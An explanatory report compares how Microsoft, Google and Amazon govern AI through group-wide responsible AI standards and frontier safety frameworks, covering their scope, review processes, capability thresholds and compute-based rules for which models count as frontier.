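# Group-wide responsible AI standards and frontier safety frameworks at Microsoft, Google and Amazon

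## Two sets of company rules for AI

Microsoft, Google and Amazon each have two sets of internal rules for artificial intelligence (AI). One is a group-wide standard, made up of the responsible AI rules and reviews meant for all of a company's AI work, from spam filters to chatbots. The other is a frontier framework, a published document in which a developer explains how it tests its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with building weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. Both sets can apply to the same model.

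At Google, the two sets of rules are partly split between the parent company and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, which produces the frontier framework. Microsoft and Amazon issue both the group-wide standard and the frontier framework as companies. Their frontier frameworks cover certain models, whichever team builds them, so which rules apply often depends on the model and only incidentally on the business unit.

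### What each set of rules does

Suppose a software team at one of these companies builds a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. A reviewer applying the group-wide standard would check whether the tool treats comparable applicants alike. The team might test it on a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and find that it shortlists 30% of the men and 18% of the women. The team would then have to correct the tool, restrict its use or drop it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists fairness among six company principles and describes a central check, before release, that teams have dealt with the risks they found. The underlying model's capability hardly matters in such a review, because even a weak model can sort CVs unfairly and the harm comes from how people use it.

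A frontier framework starts from the model's abilities, and the standard example is the ability to help someone make biological weapons. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon asks evaluators to test whether a model could give a non-expert enough interactive, expert-level instruction to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Evaluators look for "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what an internet search or other existing tools offer. In an uplift study, researchers set the same task to two groups of people, one with access to the model and one without, and compare how far each group gets. Amazon also uses automated question sets and red teaming, in which specialists attack the model as a malicious user would. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to what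 was then Amazon's most capable multimodal model, which processes text, images and video. It covers the framework's three areas: weapons, offensive cyber operations and the automation of AI research.

The level of ability that Amazon describes for weapons is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains how the laboratory sets them. Researchers trace the ways a model could cause severe harm in a given field, then work out the least ability it would need to play a part in that harm. "Early warning" tests are meant to show that a model is approaching a threshold before it reaches it. Microsoft instead grades each model on a four-step scale. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a model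 rates as medium if it gives a PhD-level expert some assistance with a known biological threat. It rates as high if it gives meaningful uplift to the same expert towards a novel threat, or to a person with a general scientific education towards a known one. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon attaches a number to "meaningful" or "material" uplift, so much depends on the judgement of whoever runs the tests.

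When a model crosses a threshold, its developers apply mitigations, which are measures that lower its risk. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its users for abuse, or secure its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that a thief would need to run it. Evaluators then test the model again, and the company has to decide whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is acceptable.

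### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available. Each framework and law sets the threshold differently, but most use either scores on capability tests or the amount of training computation.

The unit for computation is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single sum or multiplication on decimal numbers. For a language model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

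training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, FLOP. That is just below 10²⁵, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. When Microsoft fine-tunes (trains further) another company's frontier model without knowing how much compute went into the original, it counts the fine-tuning as substantial if it takes more than a third of the same figure, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

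Developers can count compute before a model exists, but it measures effort rather than ability, and compute figures date quickly. Microsoft AI's keynote transcript, *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), puts the growth in frontier training compute at a trillion-fold over 15 years. General ability is also an imperfect guide, because a cheap, narrow model can be very good at something dangerous. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that its specialised cybersecurity model beats OpenAI's much more general GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at under 2% of the cost per task, though this is the vendor's own comparison on a test it chose.

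### The three groups and their AI units

A parent is a company that controls others, usually by holding most of the votes. A subsidiary is a company controlled by a parent and has its own legal identity, whereas a division is part of a company. Affiliates are companies tied by ownership, typically two subsidiaries of one parent. The group is the parent with its divisions and all the companies it controls. These categories overlap in practice. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has its own legal entity, but Amazon manages it much like a division.

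Google has the most layers of the three companies. Alphabet is the parent, Google is its largest subsidiary, and Google DeepMind is the laboratory inside Google that trains the Gemini models. DeepMind began as an independent London company, which Google acquired in 2014 (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research team. Alphabet also owns Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, which is an affiliate of Google and not part of it. A rule for all of Google therefore doesn't cover all of Alphabet.

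Microsoft trains its own models in its Microsoft AI division, led by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. In November 2025 he announced a team there to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people across a broad range of fields. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, a contract with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a similarly broad ambition, until shortly before the announcement. Microsoft had published its frontier framework nine months before it announced this team to build frontier models.

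Microsoft has since reorganized the division. In March 2026 chief executive Satya Nadella handed the Copilot assistant to other executives who report directly to him so that Suleyman could concentrate on models, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*. Suleyman stayed involved in the wider division, which also includes the Bing search engine, according to Business Today's *Microsoft reshuffles AI leadership, brings new head of Copilot* (2026). By August, *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) was describing Ali Farhadi as the leader of the superintelligence team.

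Microsoft AI presented seven in-house models in June 2026, including its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, which it placed in the "medium-sized weight class". Seven more followed in November. Most of these models do one kind of job, such as coding, transcription or image editing, and Microsoft is still developing a general-purpose frontier model, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*. Copilot relies heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so much of the frontier AI that reaches Microsoft's customers comes from firms outside the group that have their own frontier frameworks.

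Amazon reorganised in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the departure of Rohit Prasad, who had led the company's AGI organisation. In a message to staff that Amazon published, chief executive Andy Jassy said that Peter DeSantis would report to him and run a new organisation combining the AGI team and its Nova models with chip design and quantum computing. Pieter Abbeel took over the group that builds the base model. AWS stayed separate, under Matt Garman, but it sells the Nova models that the new organisation builds. Customers get them through Bedrock, an AWS service, as Amazon notes in a report to the OECD.

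| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon |
| Unit that trains the most capable models | Microsoft AI | Google DeepMind | AGI organisation |
| Group-wide rules | Responsible AI Standard | AI Principles and related reviews | Responsible AI Governance Program |
| Frontier framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Frontier Safety Framework | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
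| Issuer of the frontier framework | Microsoft | Google DeepMind | Amazon |

### Limits by unit and limits by model

A company can limit a rule to one unit, such as a laboratory, so that only the people who work there have to follow it. Or it can limit the rule to one kind of model, in which case every department that trains, adapts or sells such a model has to follow it.

Amazon's framework applies to "frontier models developed by Amazon", so its scope did not change when the company reorganised and moved the AGI team next to the chip designers. Such a move can change who receives the warnings, because the framework sends them to, among others, the senior vice president over the model's developers. If Amazon had written the rule for the AGI organisation alone, it would not have covered a second team training a large model elsewhere in the company.

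Limiting rules to certain models has its own weakness, because someone must first decide which models count. Microsoft decides this through a preliminary screening. Its less capable models fall only under the group-wide programme, which also applies to its frontier models. Google is a mixed case because the laboratory issues the framework but identifies frontier models by comparing them with other Google models. Dragan and colleagues also presented the first version as a complement to Google's existing safety practices.

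In September 2026 the Microsoft AI division released a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide the development of its own models from 2027 onwards (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The division invited public comment on the draft through *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026). If Microsoft adopts the code, it will apply to the division's models alongside the two company-wide documents.

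### From company principles to the Seoul commitments

The group-wide standards are the older of the two sets. Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Microsoft adopted its six principles the same year. Amazon works with eight "dimensions" of responsible AI. These lists give engineers little guidance for their daily work, and the companies gradually added requirements and reviews. Microsoft's requirements are in its Responsible AI Standard, which it rebuilt over the past year without changing the principles, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

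Frontier frameworks grew out of a different concern, about abilities that models did not yet have. METR, a non-profit that specialises in testing AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names Anthropic and OpenAI as the first developers to publish frameworks, both in late 2023. Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024. Dragan and colleagues wrote then that the risks it covered were beyond the reach of existing models, and that it was meant to help Google keep the commitments in its AI Principles.

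Four days later a summit opened in Seoul, where sixteen companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that point. Microsoft and Amazon both published their frameworks that February and attributed them to the Seoul commitments in the text. Google DeepMind already had a framework, which its safety researchers had put together. This may partly explain why the documents differ in authorship, since Microsoft and Amazon were carrying out promises made in the company's name.

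### Coverage gaps and precedence conflicts

Two sets of rules for one company can fail to meet, or they can collide.

A coverage gap is a model, activity or risk that neither set fully addresses. For example, a group's industrial-supplies business might take a mid-sized model and train it further on decades of chemical laboratory records to make an assistant for its own staff. This is internal deployment, meaning use by the company's own people or systems without release to outsiders. The model isn't capable enough overall to count as a frontier model, so nobody tests whether it could help someone make weapons. The group-wide review covers privacy, accuracy and fairness, and finds no problems. The company has then followed both sets of rules without checking whether the assistant can explain how to make a nerve agent.

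A precedence conflict occurs when the two sets of rules, or the bodies applying them, lead to different decisions and one must prevail. Some disagreements are easy to settle. If a release needs approval under both sets, a refusal under either stops it. Conflicts are harder to settle when the rules require incompatible actions. For example, a laboratory might decide, as a mitigation under its frontier framework, to keep users' conversations for two years because a patient attacker may spread dangerous questions over many months, while the group's privacy rules require deletion after 30 days. The laboratory could not obey both, and delaying the release would only postpone the conflict. Microsoft acknowledges a similar tension in its framework, saying that it continues to assess the trade-offs between safety and security goals and legal and privacy considerations.

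## What the group-wide standards require

Microsoft has published the most about its group-wide rules, including the full text of the version it adopted in 2022. Google has published its principles and an outline of its reviews. Amazon has published eight headings and a short description of the teams that apply them. The companies' lists of values look similar, and all three include fairness, privacy, security and safety. The companies differ more in how they review products and how much of that process they make public.

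### The 17 goals of Microsoft's 2022 Standard

Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019 and published the second in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). The second version divides the company's six principles into 17 goals: five for accountability; three each for transparency, fairness, and reliability and safety; two for privacy and security; and one for inclusiveness. Nine of the goals apply to every AI system at Microsoft. The other eight apply only under stated conditions, such as when a system produces images that could pass for real photographs. The Standard does not list the subsidiaries it covers, so its reach depends on what counts as a Microsoft system.

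The process starts with an Impact Assessment, a written account of how a system could affect people, organisations and society. The product team fills in a template early on, typically while it is still deciding what the product is for. Before development starts, the team must submit the form to its reviewers and get their approval. Each part of Microsoft designates these reviewers through its own compliance process. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, and whenever it adds an intended use or moves the system to a new release stage.

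Most of the later steps depend on those intended uses. For each one, the team explains how the system will solve the user's problem, chooses measures of performance and sets "Responsible Release Criteria", the levels it wants the system to reach before release. It then tests the system and records the results. If evidence later shows that the system doesn't work for an intended use, the team has to either withdraw that use from its sales material and warn existing customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. Other accountability goals cover the suitability of the training data and human supervision of the system in service. Supervisors need to know when and how to interrupt the system, and to stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The team has to test whether they can do this, using a near-release version under realistic conditions.

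The transparency goals require teams to publish what a system can do and where it falls short. For a platform service that outside developers build on, teams publish this in a Transparency Note. People must also be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and teams must label synthetic images, audio and video meant for use elsewhere.

Teams largely choose their own pass marks. The recruitment tool that shortlisted 30% of the men and 18% of the women falls under employment, one of seven fields in which teams must limit differences in how a system distributes opportunities. The others are finance, education, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare. According to the full text of Microsoft's standard, released in 2022 but filed as Microsoft (2024) in the AGORA archive of AI policies, the team must write down a maximum difference between groups, either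 absolute or relative. Here the absolute difference is 12 percentage points, and the relative measure is 0.6 (18 ÷ 30), meaning the tool shortlists women at 60% of the men's rate.

If the team had set a limit of five points, it would now have to re-examine its training data, its algorithm and the algorithm's objective. Suppose the revised tool shortlists 27% of the men and 21% of the women. The six-point difference still exceeds the limit, so the team records any factors that it believes justify the difference and discloses it to customers. None of these steps requires the team to withhold the tool. Microsoft concedes in the text that it is "seldom clear" how to make such trade-offs and sends teams to their lawyers for advice.

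The reliability goals similarly require teams to define acceptable error rates and the operating conditions in which those rates should hold. Teams must also document how long it would take to roll back the whole system or switch off a single feature, and monitor the system after release. The last three goals, on privacy, security and accessibility, contain no requirements of their own and refer teams to separate company policies.

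A team that misses its own release criteria doesn't automatically have to stop. If the shortfall is in human oversight, the team must agree with its reviewers on a plan to manage it until it is fixed. For a reliability shortfall, it must reconsider the system's intended uses and correct the documentation. The strongest controls are the reviewers' approval before development and the Office of Responsible AI's authority over what Microsoft calls sensitive uses. If such a use requires extra quality criteria and the system can't meet them, the Office decides what happens next.

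None of the 17 goals in Microsoft's 2022 Standard requires a test for the dangerous abilities that frontier frameworks cover. A careful team might identify help with weapons as a possible harm, but the Standard doesn't set a level of ability at which extra safeguards become mandatory.

### Sensitive uses and the Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company's answers to a voluntary international questionnaire, defines three categories of use that receive special treatment. Restricted uses are subject to specific limits, typically on development or deployment, which the Office of Responsible AI sets and periodically updates. Unsupported uses are foreseeable ones that the team did not design or test the system for, or that Microsoft advises customers to avoid. Sensitive uses could have significant effects on individuals or society,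 and teams must report them to the Office.

In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft gives three criteria for a sensitive use, any one of which is enough:

- a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that sets priorities for access to healthcare
- significant physical or psychological injury, a possibility with safety alarms in a factory
- a restriction of human rights, for example by cameras in public spaces that could deter people from assembling

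Foreseeable misuse counts as well as intended use. The recruitment tool would almost certainly qualify, since it affects people's chances of a job.

Under the 2022 Standard, a team determines whether its system is sensitive by answering prompts in the Impact Assessment. The classification therefore depends on the candour and understanding of the people who want to release the product. Microsoft has since tightened how it classifies generative AI projects. Employees answer a small set of factual questions, software assigns requirements based on the answers, and quality checks are meant to catch mistakes. Teams still supply the facts, but they have less room to judge in their own favour.

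The Office wrote the Standard and checks that projects follow it, but other employees carry out many of the reviews. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes how this works in the company's own IT department. Each division has a corporate vice president and a lead for responsible AI. Below them are the "champions", employees who advise development teams and review their Impact Assessments. A team first registers its system in a compulsory internal tool and names the champion who should review it. Before launch, it completes a longer release assessment covering the data, possible harms and safeguards. Experts from the Office, the security and privacy teams and others join the review if the system involves generative AI or a sensitive use. The department had more than 80 AI projects under way, including an assistant that can tell employees which campus restaurant is serving a particular dish.

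Champions work in the same organisations as the teams they review, so they know the products but are less independent than outside reviewers would be. By contrast, Microsoft's central AI Red Team is independent of the product teams. It attacks the models and products that the company designates as high-risk. For everything else, the developers generally do the manual red teaming themselves, and Microsoft checks the results at the launch review.

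Microsoft also automates part of the testing. One AI model plays a hostile user and talks to the product, and another scores the conversation according to instructions from human experts. Staff compare these scores with those of human annotators and adjust the instructions where the two differ. This allows far more tests than people could score by hand. However, Microsoft acknowledges that its researchers have found significant gaps in the validity of tests in which one AI system assesses another. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the volume of testing might suggest.

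President Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott jointly lead the Responsible AI Council, which is at the top of the structure and holds quarterly oversight meetings. Microsoft's descriptions of the link to the board of directors vary in strength. In the article on the IT department, Microsoft writes that the Office "reports into" the board. In the transparency report, it writes that its responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Neither account mentions a board decision on an individual product.

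The Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 submissions between July 2025 and June 2026, roughly a quarter of the 1,900 or more that it has processed since 2019. Over 30% of the year's cases involved AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, such as operating a computer. Nearly 30%, or about 135 cases, were custom systems for particular customers, and close to 21% of those were in healthcare and life sciences. In the same period, employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review. Microsoft doesn't report alongside these figures how many submissions it rejected, delayed or sent back for changes, so they measure the reviewers' workload but give little indication of how strict the reviewers were.

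### The re-engineered Standard of 2026

*Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) treats the reworked Responsible AI Standard as the centre of the transparency report, which Microsoft published around the start of September 2026. Microsoft calls the Standard "re-engineered", by which it mainly means that it has reorganised the rules. Since 2022 it had added requirements for generative AI, then guidance on topics such as chatbots that remember their users and agents that operate computers. The new edition brings in previously separate policies, according to Microsoft's summary of the report. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new edition and considered more than 100 existing and proposed laws.

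The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers. It has separate requirements for models, for the platform services that developers build on, and for finished applications. The Deployer Chapter, the first of its kind in the Standard, covers AI applications that Microsoft obtains from other companies and uses. Staff must read the supplier's documentation, assess the risks of the particular deployment, tell users about the application's limits and monitor how it performs.

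In the Developer Chapter, Microsoft distinguishes core requirements from scenario requirements. Core requirements apply to everything in a layer, so every application must meet the core requirements for applications. The first is to "know" the technology, which means checking whether any of its features or uses need further safeguards. Scenario requirements also apply in particular cases, such as agents, frontier models or emotionally sensitive conversations.

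A companion chatbot that remembers its users would have to meet the core requirements for applications and also a new Sensitive Interactions Policy. Under that policy, developers must take steps to prevent the system from behaving as if it were human and must set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. If the chatbot could also book appointments, the requirements for agents would presumably apply too. The main practical advantage of the new structure is that Microsoft can revise one scenario without reopening the whole Standard. Since 2025, the Office has also run an Emerging Technologies programme, which gives teams provisional guidance on capabilities too new to be covered by formal policy.

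The structure also extends the group-wide rules, which in 2022 dealt almost entirely with uses, to cover a model's abilities. For example, Microsoft applies some of its most rigorous measures to systems with the greatest cyber capabilities, according to *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the post that announced the report. The frontier-model scenario also connects the Standard to the frontier framework.

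Microsoft has described this architecture in some detail but doesn't appear to have published the text. Microsoft still invites visitors to its website to explore its Responsible AI Standard, but the latest full public version seems to be from June 2022. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 17 goals remain unchanged, whether teams still need approval before development starts, or whether missing a release criterion now stops a launch.

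Some evidence of the results of the process is public. Since January 2026 Microsoft has published 20 "cards" describing the capabilities, limits and safeguards of its applications and platform services. It has also published case studies, such as one on its image generators, for which the developers concentrated on explicit violence, nudity and child safety. Microsoft also holds certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Foundry, the platform on which Microsoft's customers build their own AI applications. These certificates are evidence that an independent auditor has examined how the company manages AI, but they don't show how Microsoft decided any particular case.

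### Google's AI Principles and launch reviews

Google's current AI Principles date from February 2025 and have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Under the first, Google commits to developing and deploying AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The commitments under the second include human oversight, testing, safeguards against harmful outcomes and unfair bias, privacy, security and respect for intellectual property. This section also refers to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The third covers sharing tools and working with researchers, governments and others. In the 2025 revision, Google removed its list of AI applications that it would not pursue.

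Google's Principles are much broader than Microsoft's goals. A reviewer applying them to the recruitment tool would have to weigh faster hiring against the disadvantage to women, with a commitment to avoid unfair bias but no published procedure for measuring it. Google may well have internal procedures, but the Principles don't specify how large a difference is acceptable or who should set the limit.

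Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the company puts the Principles into practice. Google first writes more specific content policies on areas such as child safety, dangerous material and medical information. Staff then test models and products against these policies. A specialist group, the Content Adversarial Red Team, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, and Google has formed another team to test new kinds of system, such as advanced agents. Its engineers have built a closed imitation of the web where they can expose agents to realistic attacks without endangering real sites. If testers find problems, developers can train the model further or add filters around it. They can also release a product in stages to allow time to examine the risks in each language and region.

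Before a launch, experts assess whether the product needs more safeguards. Google reviews models and applications separately. Google DeepMind has its own forum for approving model releases. Applications go through central risk reviews by experts, specialised application forums and what Google calls "launch infrastructure", presumably the software that tracks its launches. A new version of Gemini can therefore be reviewed as a model and again as part of Search, Chrome or another product.

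The agent in Chrome shows why a second review is useful. It can carry out tasks on websites, so a mistake may cost the user money. Google added a separate AI model that blocks actions that don't match the user's request, and it restricted the agent to data related to the task. Users have to confirm payments, social media posts and the use of their passwords. A review of Gemini alone could hardly determine which safeguards the agent needs, because the risks come largely from what the browser allows the model to do. Google doesn't say whether a launch review prompted any of these safeguards or whether the developers had planned them from the start.

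Google also doesn't make clear whether an application forum can refuse a launch or only recommend changes. It writes that the model forum "approves" releases, but only that applications are "reviewed". It doesn't identify the members of these forums or say how many application launches it means by "many".

The timing also differs from Microsoft's. Microsoft's teams need an assessment before they start development, whereas Google describes its reviews in connection with launches. An early review can prevent a team from spending a year on a product that should never exist, while a late one can test the finished system. Microsoft requires both. Google may do the same in practice, but its public account describes the later stage in much more detail. That account does not extend the Principles or the reviews to the rest of Alphabet.

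### Amazon's eight dimensions and governance programme

Amazon organises its group-wide work around eight dimensions of responsible AI. Amazon defined each of them in a sentence the day after it launched its Nova models in December 2024:

- Fairness: results of consistent quality for different groups of people
- Explainability: outputs that people can understand and that someone can explain
- Privacy and security: proper ways of obtaining, using and protecting data and models
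- Safety: deterrence of misuse and of harmful outputs
- Controllability: means of monitoring and steering a system's behaviour
- Veracity and robustness: correct outputs, even from unexpected or hostile inputs
- Governance: good practice along the supply chain, both at the provider and at the organisation that deploys the system
- Transparency: enough information for people to make informed choices about using the system

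The definition of fairness varies. AWS's *Responsible use*, a page of documentation for the first generation of Nova models, defines it as "considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders". A team could consider how its recruitment tool affects women, find that they do worse, and still satisfy that definition. It would find the 2024 wording harder to satisfy, because that calls for consistent results. Neither version includes a measure of fairness or a limit that a team must not exceed.

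Amazon's account of Nova shows more clearly how developers use the dimensions. The Nova developers turned the dimensions into design objectives and trained the models on examples of good answers and on human preferences. For the preference training, they built a special reward model, which scores answers, using data that covered all eight dimensions. Filters check what users enter and what the models produce. The developers also wrote an internal test for each dimension and kept adding examples from red-teaming exercises, for which they collected more than 300 methods of attack. They measured unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, because a model that refused everything would pass a safety test but be useless. This account covers only one family of models, and Amazon may treat its other products quite differently.

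Much less is public about Amazon's company-wide arrangement, the Responsible AI Governance Program. According to Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a central Responsible AI Governance team works with responsible AI teams across the company to keep policies consistent and up to date. These teams write "builder requirements", the rules for employees who develop AI, and assess the builders' progress against the requirements and the eight dimensions. The requirements serve roughly the same purpose as Microsoft's Standard, but the report includes neither their text nor their number.

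Amazon also doesn't say what triggers an assessment, which could be the start of a project, a launch or a scheduled date. The phrase "assess the progress" suggests regular monitoring. The report doesn't mention a power to stop a product that falls short, though Amazon may have given its reviewers one without publicising it. Most of the report concerns the Nova models, so it is also hard to tell how the programme applies to products such as warehouse robots or product recommendations.

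### AWS's rules for customers

AWS has two other policies that could be mistaken for part of the governance programme because of their names. The AWS Acceptable Use Policy covers all of its cloud services, and the AWS Responsible AI Policy adds rules for its AI services, including bans on intentional disinformation and on deliberately bypassing safety filters. Both are terms of service that bind AWS's customers, and AWS can cut off a customer who breaks them. They don't set out how Amazon's own engineers should build or review a model. It is less clear whether Amazon's shopping or logistics teams have to follow the same terms when they use AWS.

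The Acceptable Use Policy limits what customers may do, but it also influences Amazon's developers indirectly, because AWS aims to align the Nova models with it. The developers' guidelines cover content that promotes self-harm, violence, child abuse, malicious software or discrimination, among other subjects.

AWS's documentation also assigns much of the responsibility for a product to the customer. If a recruitment firm builds a CV-ranking tool on Nova, the firm has to assess the risks and provide suitable human oversight and testing, because the tool contributes to consequential decisions about people. If Microsoft's own staff had built the tool for the firm, it would probably have gone to the Office of Responsible AI as a sensitive use. Microsoft differs less from AWS when customers build their own tools on its platform, because it also describes responsibility there as shared. Both companies'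 group-wide standards cover the services they supply much more fully than the products customers build with them.

### The three standards compared

In the table, "undisclosed" means the company's documents discussed above don't include the answer, though the company may still have a rule.

| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Teams that develop or deploy AI; list of subsidiaries undisclosed | Google teams that launch AI models or products | "Builder" teams across the company; exact scope undisclosed |
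| What starts a review | A new project, intended use or release stage, and at least once a year (2022 text) | A launch; rules for earlier stages undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Who conducts it | Champions, with the Office of Responsible AI and other experts for sensitive uses and generative AI | Central experts and application forums; membership undisclosed | Responsible AI teams, in coordination with a central governance team |
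| What it can block | The start of development, and sensitive uses that miss extra criteria (2022 text); powers under the 2026 Standard undisclosed | Undisclosed for applications | Undisclosed |
| Number of cases | More than 450 sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in the year to June 2026; refusals undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Public text of the rules | Full 2022 Standard; text of the 2026 Standard undisclosed | AI Principles; detailed review criteria undisclosed | Eight dimensions; builder requirements undisclosed |
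| Separate rules for users | Codes of conduct for particular services | Prohibited Use Policy | AWS Acceptable Use Policy and AWS Responsible AI Policy |

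## Which models the frontier frameworks cover

The group-wide standards apply, at least on paper, to almost everything the three companies call AI, while the frontier frameworks apply to only a handful of models. Each company selects those models differently. Microsoft mainly follows the law, Google compares its models with one another, and Amazon does not define "frontier model".

Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026 and still referred readers to that edition in its transparency report of around September. Google's current framework is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, the newest of the four versions that Google DeepMind listed in late July. Amazon's framework dates from February 2025. Amazon promised to revisit it at least annually and update it as necessary. It doesn't appear to have published a new edition, though it may have kept the promise by reviewing the text and leaving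 it unchanged.

### How a model comes into scope

Microsoft screens any model that falls under the frontier-model requirements of an applicable law. It gives the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as examples. A model only has to fall under one such law, so the law with the broadest definition determines which models are screened in practice. The rule is easy to apply because Microsoft's lawyers already have to work out which models these laws cover. Legislators can also widen or narrow the range of models Microsoft screens without Microsoft rewriting its internal rules.

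Microsoft lists this alignment with the law among its February 2026 changes, but it writes in the transparency report that the year's changes to the framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". Both statements can be true if Microsoft was already screening the same models.

In the screening, which Microsoft calls a leading indicator assessment, evaluators run general benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning, software engineering, and planning and tool use, rather than testing for dangerous abilities directly. They accept a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every strong model passes can't identify the strongest. If a model shows "frontier capabilities", evaluators then test it for the dangerous abilities themselves in a deeper assessment. Microsoft doesn't publish the score that triggers this assessment. It says it intends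 to make the screening more direct as tests for dangerous abilities improve.

MAI-Thinking-1, the Microsoft AI division's first reasoning model, shows how close a real case can be. It is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* page gives it 35 billion active parameters out of roughly a trillion, and only the active ones count towards the compute estimate. Lockwood, who has analysed the training run, puts the training data at 30 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb then gives:

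6 × (3.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate is below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It excludes the reinforcement learning that followed, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The largest such job used 4,864 processors. If the later training added 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under 60% of the compute used in the first stage, the model would reach the EU's threshold.

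It is therefore unclear from the public numbers whether the compute presumption required Microsoft to screen this model. In the transparency report, Microsoft names harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse as the key risks that the developers examined before the public preview in August 2026. Only cyber misuse clearly matches a category in the frontier framework. This would be consistent with Microsoft handling the model mainly under the group-wide programme, but its account of the case is a single paragraph and may omit other tests.

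Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines frontier models as general models, trained on a large data set, that have "high-impact capabilities" and whose agentic and reasoning abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". Because the comparison is only with Google's own models, Google's best general model will almost always count, even if competitors' models are far ahead of it.

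The limit also rises as Google's models improve. Suppose a Gemini model scores 80 on some index of general ability when Google's best model scores 82. It is a frontier model because it is near the top. If Google's best model scores 95 a year later, a new, cheaper model that scores 80 may not qualify, although it can do everything its predecessor could. Google doesn't explain how close "near" is, or whether it compares a model with its best model or with Google models in general, a standard that a fairly ordinary model might meet. It does reserve the right to check models "not on the frontier" for a jump in ability that would justify a full assessment.

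*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, points out that the framework now refers to "Google" where earlier editions referred to "Google DeepMind". Google DeepMind still publishes the framework, but the new wording makes it harder to argue that a powerful model from another Google team falls outside it. Google doesn't mention the change in its list of revisions, so it may not have intended to widen the scope.

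Amazon's framework covers "frontier models developed by Amazon" but doesn't define them beyond referring to risks that arise as models "scale in size and capability". It sets no compute figure and names no benchmark or model for comparison. Krishna and colleagues still applied the framework to Nova Premier and judged the model safe for public release in July 2025. Because the term isn't defined further, Amazon can include a small but dangerous model without amending the framework, but it could also leave out a large one. An outsider would struggle to show that the omission broke Amazon's own rule.

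The words "developed by Amazon" exclude the models that other companies sell through Bedrock. It is less clear whether they cover a model that Amazon's engineers take from another company and train further. Microsoft has a numerical rule for such models.

### Microsoft's fine-tuning rule

Microsoft also screens its own and other companies' models when it "substantially" fine-tunes them. Microsoft added a definition of this in February 2026:

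- If Microsoft knows how much compute went into the base model, the limit is one third of that amount.
- If it doesn't know the figure for another company's frontier model, the limit is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

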